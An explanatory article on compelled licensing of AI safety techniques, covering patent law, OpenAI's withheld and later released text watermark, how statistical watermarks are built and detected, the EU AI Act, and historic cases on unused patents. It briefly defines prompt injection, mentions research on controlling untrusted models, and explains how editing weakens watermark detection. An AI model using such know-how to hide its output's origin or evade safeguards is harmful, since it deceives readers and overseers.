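# Compelled licensing of AI safety techniques that developers withhold

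## Patents, trade secrets and withheld safety techniques

A compelled licence is permission from a state or court to use an invention against its owner's will, normally in return for payment. The usual statutory term is "compulsory" or "mandatory" licence. Governments have imposed such licences on patents for medicines, chemicals and transistors. The same issue arises with artificial intelligence (AI) because a company that builds AI systems may invent a safety technique, meaning a method that reduces the chance or severity of harm from those systems, and withhold it from competitors.

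Suppose a developer finds a way to train a language model to stop helping users break into computer networks. The method would also work on rivals' models, but the developer does not share it. How the developer withholds the method determines whether withholding it is lawful, which law could compel the developer to share it, and how much rivals would gain.

A developer may keep a safety technique secret, so that outsiders don't know how it works and may not know it exists. It may hold a patent on the technique but neither use it nor let others use it. It may use its patented technique but refuse to license it to rivals. Or it may publish the idea but withhold the know-how, meaning the training data, the settings and what it learned from failed attempts, without which another company's engineers get much poorer results. These situations can overlap, and a developer can also withhold a technique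 for reasons unrelated to rivals, as OpenAI did with a text watermark it built but chose not to release. The law treats secrecy, non-use, refusal to license and missing know-how differently, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

### What a patent gives and what a secret gives

A patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from making, using or selling an invention, typically for around 20 years. In the United States, the owner has no general duty to use the invention or to let anyone else use it. *Public Patent Powers*, a survey of American patent statutes in the Michigan Law Review, explains that the owner can usually decide whether to license and on what terms, within limits set by antitrust law and some other statutes. In return for the patent, the applicant must publicly describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it.

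A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It needs no application and has no expiry date, but it gives much weaker protection than a patent. Trade secret law punishes theft and breach of confidence, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. If a second laboratory develops the same training method through its own experiments, the first has no claim against it.

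Anyone can read a patented safety technique, but the owner can stop rivals from using it, even those who invented it independently. If a developer keeps the technique secret instead, any rival who works it out may use it immediately. *Public Patent Powers* notes an exception to the patent owner's rights for people who were already using an invention before someone else applied to patent it, who may continue to use it. A laboratory that uses a safeguard in secret therefore has some protection against a rival who patents it later.

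A patent licence may also not give a rival everything it needs to use a safety technique. The licence is in essence a promise not to sue. It does not oblige the owner to send a dataset or lend an engineer, and the published description may leave out a good deal. American law requires an applicant to disclose the best way the inventor knows of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 courts can no longer invalidate a patent for failure to do so. The omitted details may account for most of an AI safeguard's value. For example, a patent could describe how to train a filter for dangerous requests without including the labelled examples that make it accurate, or the threshold at which it stops blocking harmless requests. Parties to a voluntary licence can bargain for technical help, but a rival with a compelled licence gets that help only if the order provides for it.

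### Injunction and payment

Legal scholars distinguish two ways of protecting a right. Under a "property rule", nobody may take it without the owner's consent. Courts enforce this rule for patents through injunctions, which are orders to stop infringing. Under a "liability rule", anyone may take the right if they pay a sum set by a third party. *Public Patent Powers* borrows these terms from a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed and observes that patent law mixes the two rules.

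In a hypothetical case, a safeguard is worth $50 million a year to a rival, and a court would set a reasonable royalty at $5 million. An owner who can get an injunction can ask for up to $50 million or refuse to license the safeguard at all. If the court will order only payment, the owner receives $5 million and cannot stop the rival from using the safeguard. A compelled licence moves the owner from the first position to the second, weaker one, though the rival still has to pay.

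American courts sometimes bring about the same result as a compulsory licence by refusing to grant an injunction against an infringer. Judges granted these injunctions routinely for much of the country's history, but in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) the Supreme Court told them to apply the ordinary test. The patent owner must show four things: that it has suffered an injury money cannot repair, that damages would be inadequate, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. A judge might hesitate, on public interest grounds, to order a company to switch off a working safeguard. But without a licence in advance, a rival must infringe before it learns whether a court will let it continue, and the court can triple the damages if the infringement was wilful.

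A right to use a secret technique at a fair price is worth nothing to a rival that does not know the method, so a compulsory licensing order must also require disclosure. Unlike a wrong royalty, which can be corrected later, disclosure cannot be undone. This is one reason forced disclosure raises the constitutional question of whether the state has taken property.

| Situation | What a rival lacks | What an effective order must contain |
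|---|---|---|
| Secret method | The method, and often any sign that it exists | Disclosure, with limits on who may see it |
| Patented and unused | Permission; a working version may not exist anywhere | A licence, after which the rival does the development |
| Patented, used and refused to others | Permission, and whatever the patent leaves out | A licence, with technical help where the description falls short |
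| Published without the know-how | Data, settings and experience | Transfer of know-how, and a licence if there is also a patent |

### Patents on AI methods in the United States

Patent remedies matter only if developers can patent safety techniques. American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, and they count mathematics as abstract. A patent claim is the sentence that defines what the owner may exclude others from doing. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), judges have asked whether a claim amounts to an abstract idea and, if it does, whether it adds an inventive concept. Training a neural network consists of mathematical operations, so this test poses a problem for almost any AI method.

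The US Patent and Trademark Office currently takes the view more favorable to patent applicants. Its leading case, *Ex parte Desjardins*, arose from an application by Google's laboratory DeepMind, as Foley & Lardner's *From Abstract to Applied* notes. The invention addresses "catastrophic forgetting", a network's tendency to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. According to Mondaq's *More Than Math*, the method trains a model on one task, estimates how much each parameter matters to that task, and then trains the model on a second task while adjusting the parameters to protect performance on the first. The Office's appeal board had rejected this as abstract. On 26 September 2025, a review panel reversed the board in an opinion by the Office's director, John Squires. The panel agreed that the claims included mathematics but found that the claimed method improved how the model itself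 works.

In November 2025 the Office made the decision binding on its own examiners and boards. *Desjardins* establishes that a training method can be eligible subject matter for a patent, but it did not give DeepMind one. The notice, USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025), adds that DeepMind's claims still stood rejected because the Office considered them obvious.

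Deputy Commissioner Charles Kim then added the decision to the examiners' manual. In *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025), dated 5 December, he said the change introduced no new practice and described a two-part check. The application must explain the technical improvement in enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise it, not just assert it, and the claim must include the steps that produce the improvement. Some of the older cases in the memo involve technology similar to AI safeguards. Courts had upheld claims to a virus-scanning method and a method of detecting suspicious network activity, but had struck down an email filter because nothing in its claims addressed the problem its owner said it solved.

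Later practice has been consistent with this. In *Ex parte Carmody*, the appeal board reversed another rejection on 30 December 2025 because the claims set out a modular machine-learning design that improved how the system operated (Bloomberg Government, *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case*, 2026). Glass and Keane (2026) report in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin* that the Office has since also updated its guidance on the declarations applicants can file to support eligibility.

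The Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, is stricter. In *Recentive v. Fox* (April 2025), it invalidated four patents on the use of machine learning to schedule television broadcasts. One of them allowed for "any suitable machine learning technology", which the court counted against it. According to Mondaq's *Not A Categorical Ban*, the judges confined their holding to patents that apply generic machine learning to a new kind of data and disclose no improvement to the models. The Supreme Court declined to hear Recentive's appeal in December 2025 (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims*, 2025).

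The Federal Circuit has continued to apply the rule. *The Recentive Ratchet* (Crouch, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 the court used *Recentive* against a patent on processing natural language that Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had asserted against Amazon's Alexa. In July, in *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, it rejected two patents on judging the fit of dental aligners from patients' photographs. The claims required a network trained on more than 1,000 labelled dental images, and the law firm Sterne Kessler reports that the judges treated such training as a conventional part of machine learning. Neither 2026 decision is binding precedent, but both went against the patents. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court denied two more petitions about eligibility, according to *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026). *USPTO-Fed. Circ.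 Split Complicates Machine Learning Patents* (Kiklis, 2026) concludes that the Patent Office and the Federal Circuit give completely different answers on eligibility.

Some safety techniques are probably patentable and others are not. A new training procedure that makes a model forget how to synthesise a toxin, while keeping the rest of its chemistry, resembles the DeepMind application. A filter made by training an off-the-shelf network on labelled dangerous prompts is closer to the dental patents. The Office's guidance does not bind judges, so a developer might obtain a patent on either technique and have it invalidated when it sues to enforce it. A rival has less need of a compelled licence when a patent is doubtful, because it can use the method and contest the patent. The doubt also gives developers a reason to keep their techniques secret, and a patent licence would not give rivals access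 to those secrets.

None of these three court cases set one AI laboratory against another over a safety technique, and the large developers' stated policy suggests that such suits are unlikely. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) found that AI companies combined patents, trade secrets and open-source releases, and that many patented aggressively while sharing the same technology freely. The patents deterred lawsuits because a company that sued could expect a countersuit. Spokespeople for Google and DeepMind said that they held patents "defensively, not with the intent to start fights with others". They stated this intention before the present commercial race, and it gives nobody a licence. A company that holds a patent defensively keeps the full right to refuse to license it, unless it has limited that right through a patent pledge or a patent pool.

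### Evidence that laboratories withhold safety work

Secrecy is harder to observe than a lawsuit, and most of the evidence comes from people who have worked inside the laboratories. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy and said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays a more pointed allegation from the same report, that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

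These accounts support the claim that commercial motives now shape what DeepMind publishes, but they provide less evidence about safety techniques. A paper that exposes a weakness in a model is safety information, and suppressing it may matter a great deal to users, but it is not a method that a rival could license.

Testimony about OpenAI is more directly relevant but more limited. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work is unpublished and that it should do more to publish it. The work he described included defences against bioweapons misuse and against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model in the text it reads. He did not say that OpenAI was keeping these methods from competitors. Another insider said the work goes unpublished because the company rewards staff more for putting safeguards into products than for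 writing papers. An anonymous Anthropic researcher described a policy of publishing safety research even when that hurts the company commercially, but acknowledged that some work stays internal.

Publication counts do not settle whether developers are withholding safety techniques. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 concerned better use of human feedback in training and 19 concerned interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings. None concerned techniques for controlling a model that its developer does not trust. The three companies may have done no such work, or they may have done it and kept it to themselves. Delaney, Guest and Williams acknowledge that their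 method cannot detect unpublished research.

Some writers on AI safety call the withholding of safety techniques for commercial reasons "safety hoarding". They suggest that a laboratory might hold back a technique to advertise its own products as safer or to avoid attention from regulators, and that rivals would then build more powerful systems without it while researchers elsewhere repeated the work. They describe this argument as speculative and think that innocent causes probably account for most unpublished work.

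Developers also may not profit from withholding every kind of safety technique. Customers will pay for a model that does not leak their data, but they have much less reason to pay one supplier extra for a lower chance of worldwide catastrophe, since other suppliers' customers and everyone else would share that benefit. The commercial motive to withhold should therefore be strongest where a single method improves both safety and the product. Delaney and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, and it also made chatbots more helpful.

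Developers also have plausible innocent reasons for not publishing safety techniques. Writing a paper takes weeks that researchers could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too small to be worth it. Delaney and colleagues point out that attackers can learn how to get around a safeguard from a description of it, and that publication may have national security implications where foreign governments are among the readers. These security concerns weigh more heavily against publication than against licensing, because a developer can license a method to one competitor under a duty of confidence without revealing it to attackers who read the journals.

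## OpenAI's text watermark, a technique built but not released

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the words a language model chooses. Someone with the right key can use it to tell that the model probably wrote a passage. It is a modest safety technique, useful mainly against cheating and machine-written propaganda passed off as human work. OpenAI had a working watermark by 2023 but left ChatGPT's text unmarked for another three years. In October 2026 it announced that it would mark text for users in the European Union, where the law now requires this.

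The Wall Street Journal revealed the project on 4 August 2024. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes the newspaper's report that OpenAI's staff had debated the watermark for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about a year. One insider said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* reports that internal documents described the watermark as 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had produced enough new text. That figure does not measure how often the detector would flag human writing by mistake.

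The debate was partly commercial. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one (the Journal, quoted in Willison, 2024). But nearly a third of ChatGPT's own users said a detector would put them off (The Decoder, 2024), and Digital Trends adds that 69% expected such a tool to be unreliable and to cause false accusations of cheating. A different detector, which OpenAI released in January 2023, gave them some reason to think so. It was a classifier that judged finished text without any watermark, and it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly labelled 9% of human writing as AI-written. OpenAI withdrew it within the year.

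OpenAI updated *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) on the day of the Journal's report to give its reasons for not releasing the watermark. The company said the method was highly accurate and survived small local changes, but bad actors could easily defeat it by changing the whole text. It was also concerned that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, such as non-native English speakers. It had prioritised marking images and audio because it considered those media riskier. It was also worried about the total number of errors. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written passage in 1,000, checking 10 million essays that students wrote themselves would produce 10,000 false accusations.

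The Journal's account includes the risk of losing customers, which that list omits. Both accounts may be true, and neither suggests that OpenAI wanted to keep the method from its rivals. A company that marks its text while competitors do not may lose users who dislike being identified. Letting competitors use the method would remove that disadvantage only if they used it.

### How a statistical watermark works

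A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit next, and a random number normally determines which is used.

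A watermark changes where that random number comes from. The software uses a secret key and the last few words of the text to calculate pseudo-random numbers. These look random, but anyone with the key can calculate them again. In a red-green watermark, the software uses these numbers to divide the vocabulary into new green and red halves at each step, then makes the green words slightly more likely. If "overcast" and "grey" each had a 50% chance and only "grey" is green, the chance of "grey" might rise to 60%.

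The detector has the key, so it can work out which words were green at each position and count how many the text contains. A person writing without the key picks green words about half the time. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 60%, and the detector's operator wants to flag no more than 1% of human-written passages. The results then depend on length:

| Length in tokens | Green tokens expected in human text | Green tokens expected in marked text | Count needed to flag the text | Marked texts detected |
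|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 15 | 19 | 7% |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 63 | 31% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 117 | 69% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 224 | 95% |

The same watermark is almost useless at 25 tokens but dependable at 400. The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the chance variation in human writing grows only with the square root of the length. At 100 tokens, the surplus is 10 and the chance variation, measured as a standard deviation, is 5. At 400 tokens, they are 40 and 10, so four times as much text makes the signal twice as clear.

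A red-green watermark makes some words more likely than the probabilities the model assigned them. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a method that avoids this. His scheme, called Gumbel-max, gives each candidate word a keyed number drawn from a particular bell-like distribution, adds the logarithm of the word's probability, and picks the word with the highest total. If the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%, the logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92. With keyed numbers of 0.30 and 1.10, the totals are −0.21 and 0.18, so the software writes "grey". Across many different contexts, it still picks "overcast" 60% of the time, matching the probability the model assigned.

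The detector checks whether the tokens in a text had unusually high keyed numbers. It converts each number into a percentile Y between 0 and 1 and adds up −log(1 − Y) over the whole text. In human writing, each token contributes 1 on average. In the example, "grey" contributes 1.26. One token's score isn't enough to identify watermarked text, but an average well above 1 over several hundred tokens is very unlikely to arise by chance.

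Both designs work only where there is more than one suitable next word. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark cannot affect the choice. Facts, mathematics and much computer code therefore carry a weaker mark than an essay does. Editing also weakens the mark. A positive result shows that the model was probably involved at some point but not how much a person contributed, and a negative result does not show that a person wrote the text.

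### Google's published alternative

Google DeepMind described its own method, SynthID-Text, in a Nature paper in October 2024, about two months after the Journal's report. To choose each word, the software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, with keyed numbers deciding each round. As with Aaronson's method, a detector later checks whether the chosen words had unusually high keyed numbers.

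Google tested the watermark on its live Gemini service. The paper compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to nearly 20 million responses, some with the watermark and some without. There was no statistically significant difference, and human raters in a separate controlled study saw no difference in quality either, according to Anthropic. This is good evidence that a watermark need not make answers worse, but it does not show whether people would leave a service because others could identify its text, which was the question OpenAI's user survey raised.

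Google also released the code as open source, so competitors could use it without a court order. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records that the company adopted the related SynthID marks for images in May 2026, through a partnership with Google, and for audio in July.

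It is unclear whether either Google or OpenAI has patented its text watermark. A Google patent may matter little to users of SynthID-Text, because Google published the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also licenses any Google patent that the released code would otherwise infringe. A company that wrote its own version from the Nature paper might not have that protection. Aaronson's proposal has been public since 2022, so it would be hard for anyone who applied later to patent the basic idea, because a patent requires something new. An American patent on a narrower version would still face the courts' objections to claims on mathematics.

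### OpenAI's release of textGrain

OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents it as a response to the EU's AI Act and describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company said it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding tool, over the following weeks, but only in the EU. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*, developers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector for now.

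TextGrain may not be the method that OpenAI held back in 2024. Its design draws on watermarking research from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that OpenAI at least revised the method substantially. The main new feature is control over how much entropy, the measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are, the watermark uses. Aaronson's method always picks the same word for a given key and preceding words, so a model given the same prompt twice tends to repeat itself. TextGrain leaves part of the choice to chance. Xiang Li, who co-wrote OpenAI's technical report, compared entropy to money in an interview with Desmarais for *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, saying that the developer decides how much of it to spend on the watermark.

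OpenAI tested the detector on answers to everyday questions about psychology, setting it to flag about 1% of unmarked passages. It found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was much worse in subjects such as mathematics (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex*, 2026). OpenAI says textGrain matched or outperformed SynthID-Text, but nobody outside the company has verified the comparison. Researchers at Cornell University and at the Kempelen Institute in Bratislava told Desmarais that they had only just received access and had not started their evaluations.

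textGrain, which leaves more of the choice to chance, can also be harder to detect, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) showed mathematically in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. They consider a text of n tokens in which people have edited away much of the watermark. The share of positions that still carry it shrinks as n to the power −p, and the chance that the model picks anything other than the most likely token shrinks as n to the power −q. In the basic version of textGrain, a detector can succeed on long texts only if p + q is less than 1/2. For Aaronson's method, the condition is that 2p + q is less than 1. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, the first sum is 0.6 and the second is 0.8, so Aaronson's mark remains detectable in principle and textGrain's does not. They also constructed a toy watermark that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and stays detectable in a case where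 textGrain fails. They therefore attribute the loss of detectability to the way OpenAI built textGrain rather than to preserving randomness in itself.

### A duty to license and a duty to use

Suppose a court had ordered OpenAI in 2024 to license its watermark to competitors. Google already had its own method, and Anthropic could have taken the licence or waited two months for Google's paper and code. A compelled licence adds little once a comparable method is public. ChatGPT's text would also have stayed unmarked, because an order to license does not require the owner to use its invention, and American patent law generally does not either. Getting that text marked would have required a legal duty to use some method.

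A licence also would not have helped a teacher check whether ChatGPT wrote an essay. Each developer has its own key, so a competitor that licensed OpenAI's method still could not recognise text from ChatGPT. The teacher needs access to OpenAI's detector, which OpenAI still restricts. Anthropic has promised to offer a detection service for Claude's text. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that OpenAI plans to make textGrain open source. Outsiders could then study the method, but OpenAI would not have to publish its key.

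Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. The method must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave providers of older systems until 2 December (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). A provider that fails to mark its output faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

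The Act requires a result but lets each developer choose its technique. Interia Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* notes that providers can use a watermark, metadata (information attached to a file about its origin) or another technical method. The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing, such as spelling correction, and the European Commission also lists source code among the exclusions. The duty does not oblige a developer to share its method with a competitor.

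A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail of Article 50, which binds everyone it covers. About 190 organisations had signed the code by August 2026, and Information Age lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that signatories can rely on the code's measures to show compliance, whereas a company that uses other measures must prove that they are good enough. The code does not require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens. This limit is sensible because detectors perform poorly on short passages, but it exempts most social media posts and many product reviews.

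Thomas Souverain, a researcher on AI ethics in Paris, told Desmarais that the Act's criteria set no measurable thresholds for how well a watermark must work, and that it is too early to say whether textGrain meets the criteria. A developer could therefore choose a weaker watermark that preserves more variety in its model's writing, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that a stronger one was technically feasible. Public methods make that argument easier, because the regulator can compare the developer's results with SynthID-Text's on the same kind of text.

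American law requires less. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026. The act requires providers to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting it. A provider that licenses its system to another company must also require that company by contract to keep the system's ability to add the disclosure. Licensing remains voluntary, and the disclosure rules cover only media that OpenAI was already marking.

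The companies' decisions about where to mark text fit this difference in the law. OpenAI said it was adding its watermark to comply with the AI Act, and it applies the watermark by default only in the EU. A student using ChatGPT in the United States therefore still receives unmarked text by default. Anthropic gave the same reason but applied its watermark worldwide, because it did not yet have a reliable way to limit it by region.

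## The 1908 paper bag case and the right to leave a patent unused

No American law obliged OpenAI to use the watermark it had built, and owning a patent on it would not have changed that. The leading authority is *Continental Paper Bag Company v. Eastern Paper Bag Company*, a 1908 U.S. Supreme Court case about a machine for folding the bottoms of paper bags. The Court held that Eastern could get an injunction against a competitor whose machines infringed its patent, even though Eastern had owned the patent for years without using it.

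### The machine and the idle patent

William Liddell's 1896 patent covered part of a machine for making self-opening square bags, which have a flat bottom. His mechanism opened one end of a folded paper tube and creased it into a diamond shape, which other machinery then flattened and pasted. Earlier machines had made this fold either with a plate that slid back and forth over a flat surface or with fingers on a rotating cylinder. Liddell combined the plate with the cylinder. A plate swinging on a pivot would normally touch a turning cylinder at only one point, but it had to stay in contact for some distance to make the fold, so Liddell let the pivot move away from the cylinder.

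Continental's machine solved the same problem by letting the surface of the cylinder sink away from the plate. Continental said it had built the machine under a patent granted to another inventor, Claussen. The courts still found infringement under the doctrine of equivalents, which extends a patent to devices that differ from the one described but do the same job in much the same way. Nobody before Liddell had made a plate and a cylinder work together, so the judges read his patent broadly. An unused patent can therefore stop a competitor that has a working product based on its own solution.

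Continental's machines had been a commercial success for some years. The only machine anyone had built to Liddell's design was an exhibit for the lawsuit, made at a cost of many thousands of dollars. In *Continental Paper Bag Co. v. Eastern Paper Bag Co.* (1906), the appeals court ruling that the Supreme Court reviewed, Judge Lowell could find no reason in the evidence for Eastern's non-use of the patent. The trial judge, Putnam, had gone further, writing that Eastern had "locked up its patent" and was one of many manufacturers that collected patents to protect their business and shut out competitors. He added that such a wealthy company could not plead lack of money.

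Eastern's lawyer did little to contradict him. According to the dissent published with Lowell's opinion, the lawyer told the appeals court that Eastern did not need the machines and added, "We hold the patent to control." Continental gave the Supreme Court a more ordinary explanation, that Eastern could make more money with its old machines than with Liddell's because of the cost of building new ones, though the new machines might have made better bags.

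### Continental's case for damages without an injunction

Continental accepted that Eastern could sue for damages and objected only to the injunction. Judges grant injunctions under the rules of equity, which give them some discretion over remedies. Continental argued that an owner who had "long and always and unreasonably" left an invention unused should not get an injunction. It would have excused an owner who lacked the money to use a patent or could not persuade anyone else to take it up. But Eastern could have used the invention or licensed it for a reasonable royalty, and had done neither in the five years before it sued.

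Continental relied on the Constitution, which lets Congress grant patents "to promote the progress of science and useful arts". A patent that kept an invention out of use for its whole term, then 17 years, did not seem to do that. Continental also pointed out that infringers had often made the same invention independently at about the same time, and that nearly every foreign country refused to help the owner of an unused patent in this way.

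If this argument had succeeded, Continental would have kept its machines running and paid to do so, much like the holder of a compelled licence. The argument had some precedent in *Hoe v. Knap* (1886), where Judge Blodgett ruled that a patent owner must either use its invention or let others use it on reasonable terms. He let the infringer continue for the time being if it posted a bond to cover any damages. By 1908, however, several appeals courts had taken the opposite view.

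Judge Aldrich, dissenting in the appeals court, proposed a narrower rule. He would have allowed injunctions for ordinary non-use, which can have good explanations. He objected to a company acquiring a patent and holding it idle to push the trade towards a different machine. Eastern wanted an injunction on Liddell's patent to protect its business in older machines, which Continental was not copying. Aldrich reasoned that if a company could buy and suppress one competing patent for this purpose, it could do the same with all of them.

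### The holding and the question left open

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Eastern. Justice McKenna wrote that a patent gives its owner the right to exclude others, and that the owner may use or not use its property "without question of motive". Shutting out competitors was the essence of the right, he reasoned, so Eastern's wish to do so could not count against the company. McKenna also thought damages were a poor substitute for an injunction, because they compensate for one infringement and leave the owner to sue again over the next.

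In 1832 Congress required foreign patent owners to bring their inventions into public use in the United States within a year, but it repealed that rule in 1836. It also knew that other countries penalised non-use. McKenna also inferred from this history that Congress had considered the problem and chosen a different policy. This is a sound reason for a court not to invent a general duty to use patents, though it is little help in judging whether the policy was wise.

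Part of the opinion depends on the facts of the paper bag business. The Court doubted that Eastern's non-use was unreasonable, since avoiding the expense of re-equipping a factory is a normal business motive. It also noted that nobody had complained of a shortage of bags or a rise in prices. Someone challenging an unused safety patent might be able to show much greater harm to the public, in injuries that the invention would have prevented.

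The Court did not decide whether a court might ever refuse an injunction in view of the public interest. Justice Harlan dissented and would have refused the injunction in this case on grounds of public policy. The majority therefore established that leaving a patent unused does not by itself forfeit the right to an injunction, but it did not address what should happen when an injunction would endanger people.

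### Justice Douglas's challenge and the 1988 amendment

The strongest attack on the rule came in 1945, in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Special Equipment Co. v. Coe*. The case concerned a machine that prepared pears for canning by cutting off their stems, then splitting, peeling and coring them. The inventor wanted a second patent on the same machine without its splitting knife, to stop competitors from leaving out the knife, having workers split the pears by hand, and copying everything else. The appeals court refused him the patent because it believed he did not intend to make the simpler machine.

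The majority reversed. It found no proof that the inventor meant to suppress anything, and it considered protecting his complete machine a legitimate use of the second patent. It observed that Congress had often received but never adopted proposals to cancel unused patents or make their owners license them. But it again declined to decide whether a court should refuse an injunction to an owner who intended never to use its invention.

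Justice Douglas, joined by Justices Black and Murphy, wanted to overrule *Continental Paper Bag*. He argued that a patent is a privilege granted for a public purpose and that the 1908 decision had put the owner's interest first. The statute at the time gave an inventor the exclusive right "to make, use, and vend" an invention, and Douglas did not see how those words included a right to do none of these things. He asked readers to imagine someone patenting the cure for a dread disease and keeping it from patients for 17 years. He saw no difference in principle between that case and any other in which an owner suppressed an invention for its own advantage.

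He proposed that the Patent Office refuse a patent when the applicant clearly intended to suppress the invention. If the Office had already issued the patent, anyone should be allowed to use the invention "at least on payment of reasonable royalties". He made an exception for inventors who meant to use their patents but had not yet found the money or started production.

Douglas's example of the cure is effective because most people would find the result intolerable, but it is a less convincing reason to treat every idle patent alike. A company may leave a patent unused because a later invention works better, and an order to license that patent would do little good. His argument also needed evidence of suppression, which the pear case lacked. Justice Rutledge, who dissented separately, thought the Court should wait for a case with a proper record on the point.

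Congress eventually sided with patent owners in the Patent Misuse Reform Act of 1988, which amended section 271(d) of the patent statute. That section lists conduct that does not amount to misuse, which is a defence to infringement. When a defendant proves misuse, courts stop enforcing the patent against anyone until the owner has ended the abuse and its effects. Under the amendment, a court may not find an owner guilty of misuse, or deny relief to an owner otherwise entitled to it, because the owner "refused to license or use any rights to the patent".

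This rules out one way of reaching Douglas's result, since an infringer can't now defeat a patent by proving that the owner suppressed it. Its effect on injunctions is less certain. A patent owner can argue that an injunction is a form of relief, so the amendment forbids a court to refuse one because of non-use. An infringer can reply that an owner who receives damages has received relief, and that judges may still consider non-use when assessing how badly the infringement hurts the owner. The amendment also leaves antitrust law in place, and European courts have gone further than American ones in using such law against a single company's refusal to license.

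### Milwaukee's sewage plant

In the 1930s, a court had already faced a conflict between a patent and public health. The case concerned activated sludge treatment, which purifies sewage by blowing air through it while it is mixed with sludge rich in bacteria that consume the waste. Researchers in Manchester, England, worked out the biology in 1913 and 1914 and published it. Walter Jones, an engineer who was developing equipment with some of them, patented the process and apparatus.

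Milwaukee built a plant that used the method, and its experience also shows that a published idea can lack the know-how needed to apply it. The city's chief engineer received the Manchester papers in August 1914 but could not design a working plant from them. In September he wrote to one of the scientists, Gilbert Fowler, for a fuller description of the process.

Activated Sludge, Inc., which held the American patents, sued Milwaukee and won an injunction. In 1934 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit agreed that the patents were valid and that the city had infringed them, but it cancelled the injunction because closing the plant would have left the city with nowhere to send its raw sewage except Lake Michigan. The company suggested that chemical treatment could limit the danger, but the judges were unwilling to take that risk with the health of more than half a million people. In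 *Milwaukee v. Activated Sludge, Inc.* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court let the decision stand by declining to review it.

Milwaukee's sewerage commission still had to pay $818,000 under a judgment that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit entered in *Activated Sludge, Inc. v. Sewerage Commission of Milwaukee* (1938). The two sides had agreed on the sum, so it isn't a judge's estimate of a fair royalty. Manchester had done much better by settling early. Much of the research had taken place at Manchester's expense, and Jones gave the city free use of the process and promised to supply equipment at cost plus 10%.

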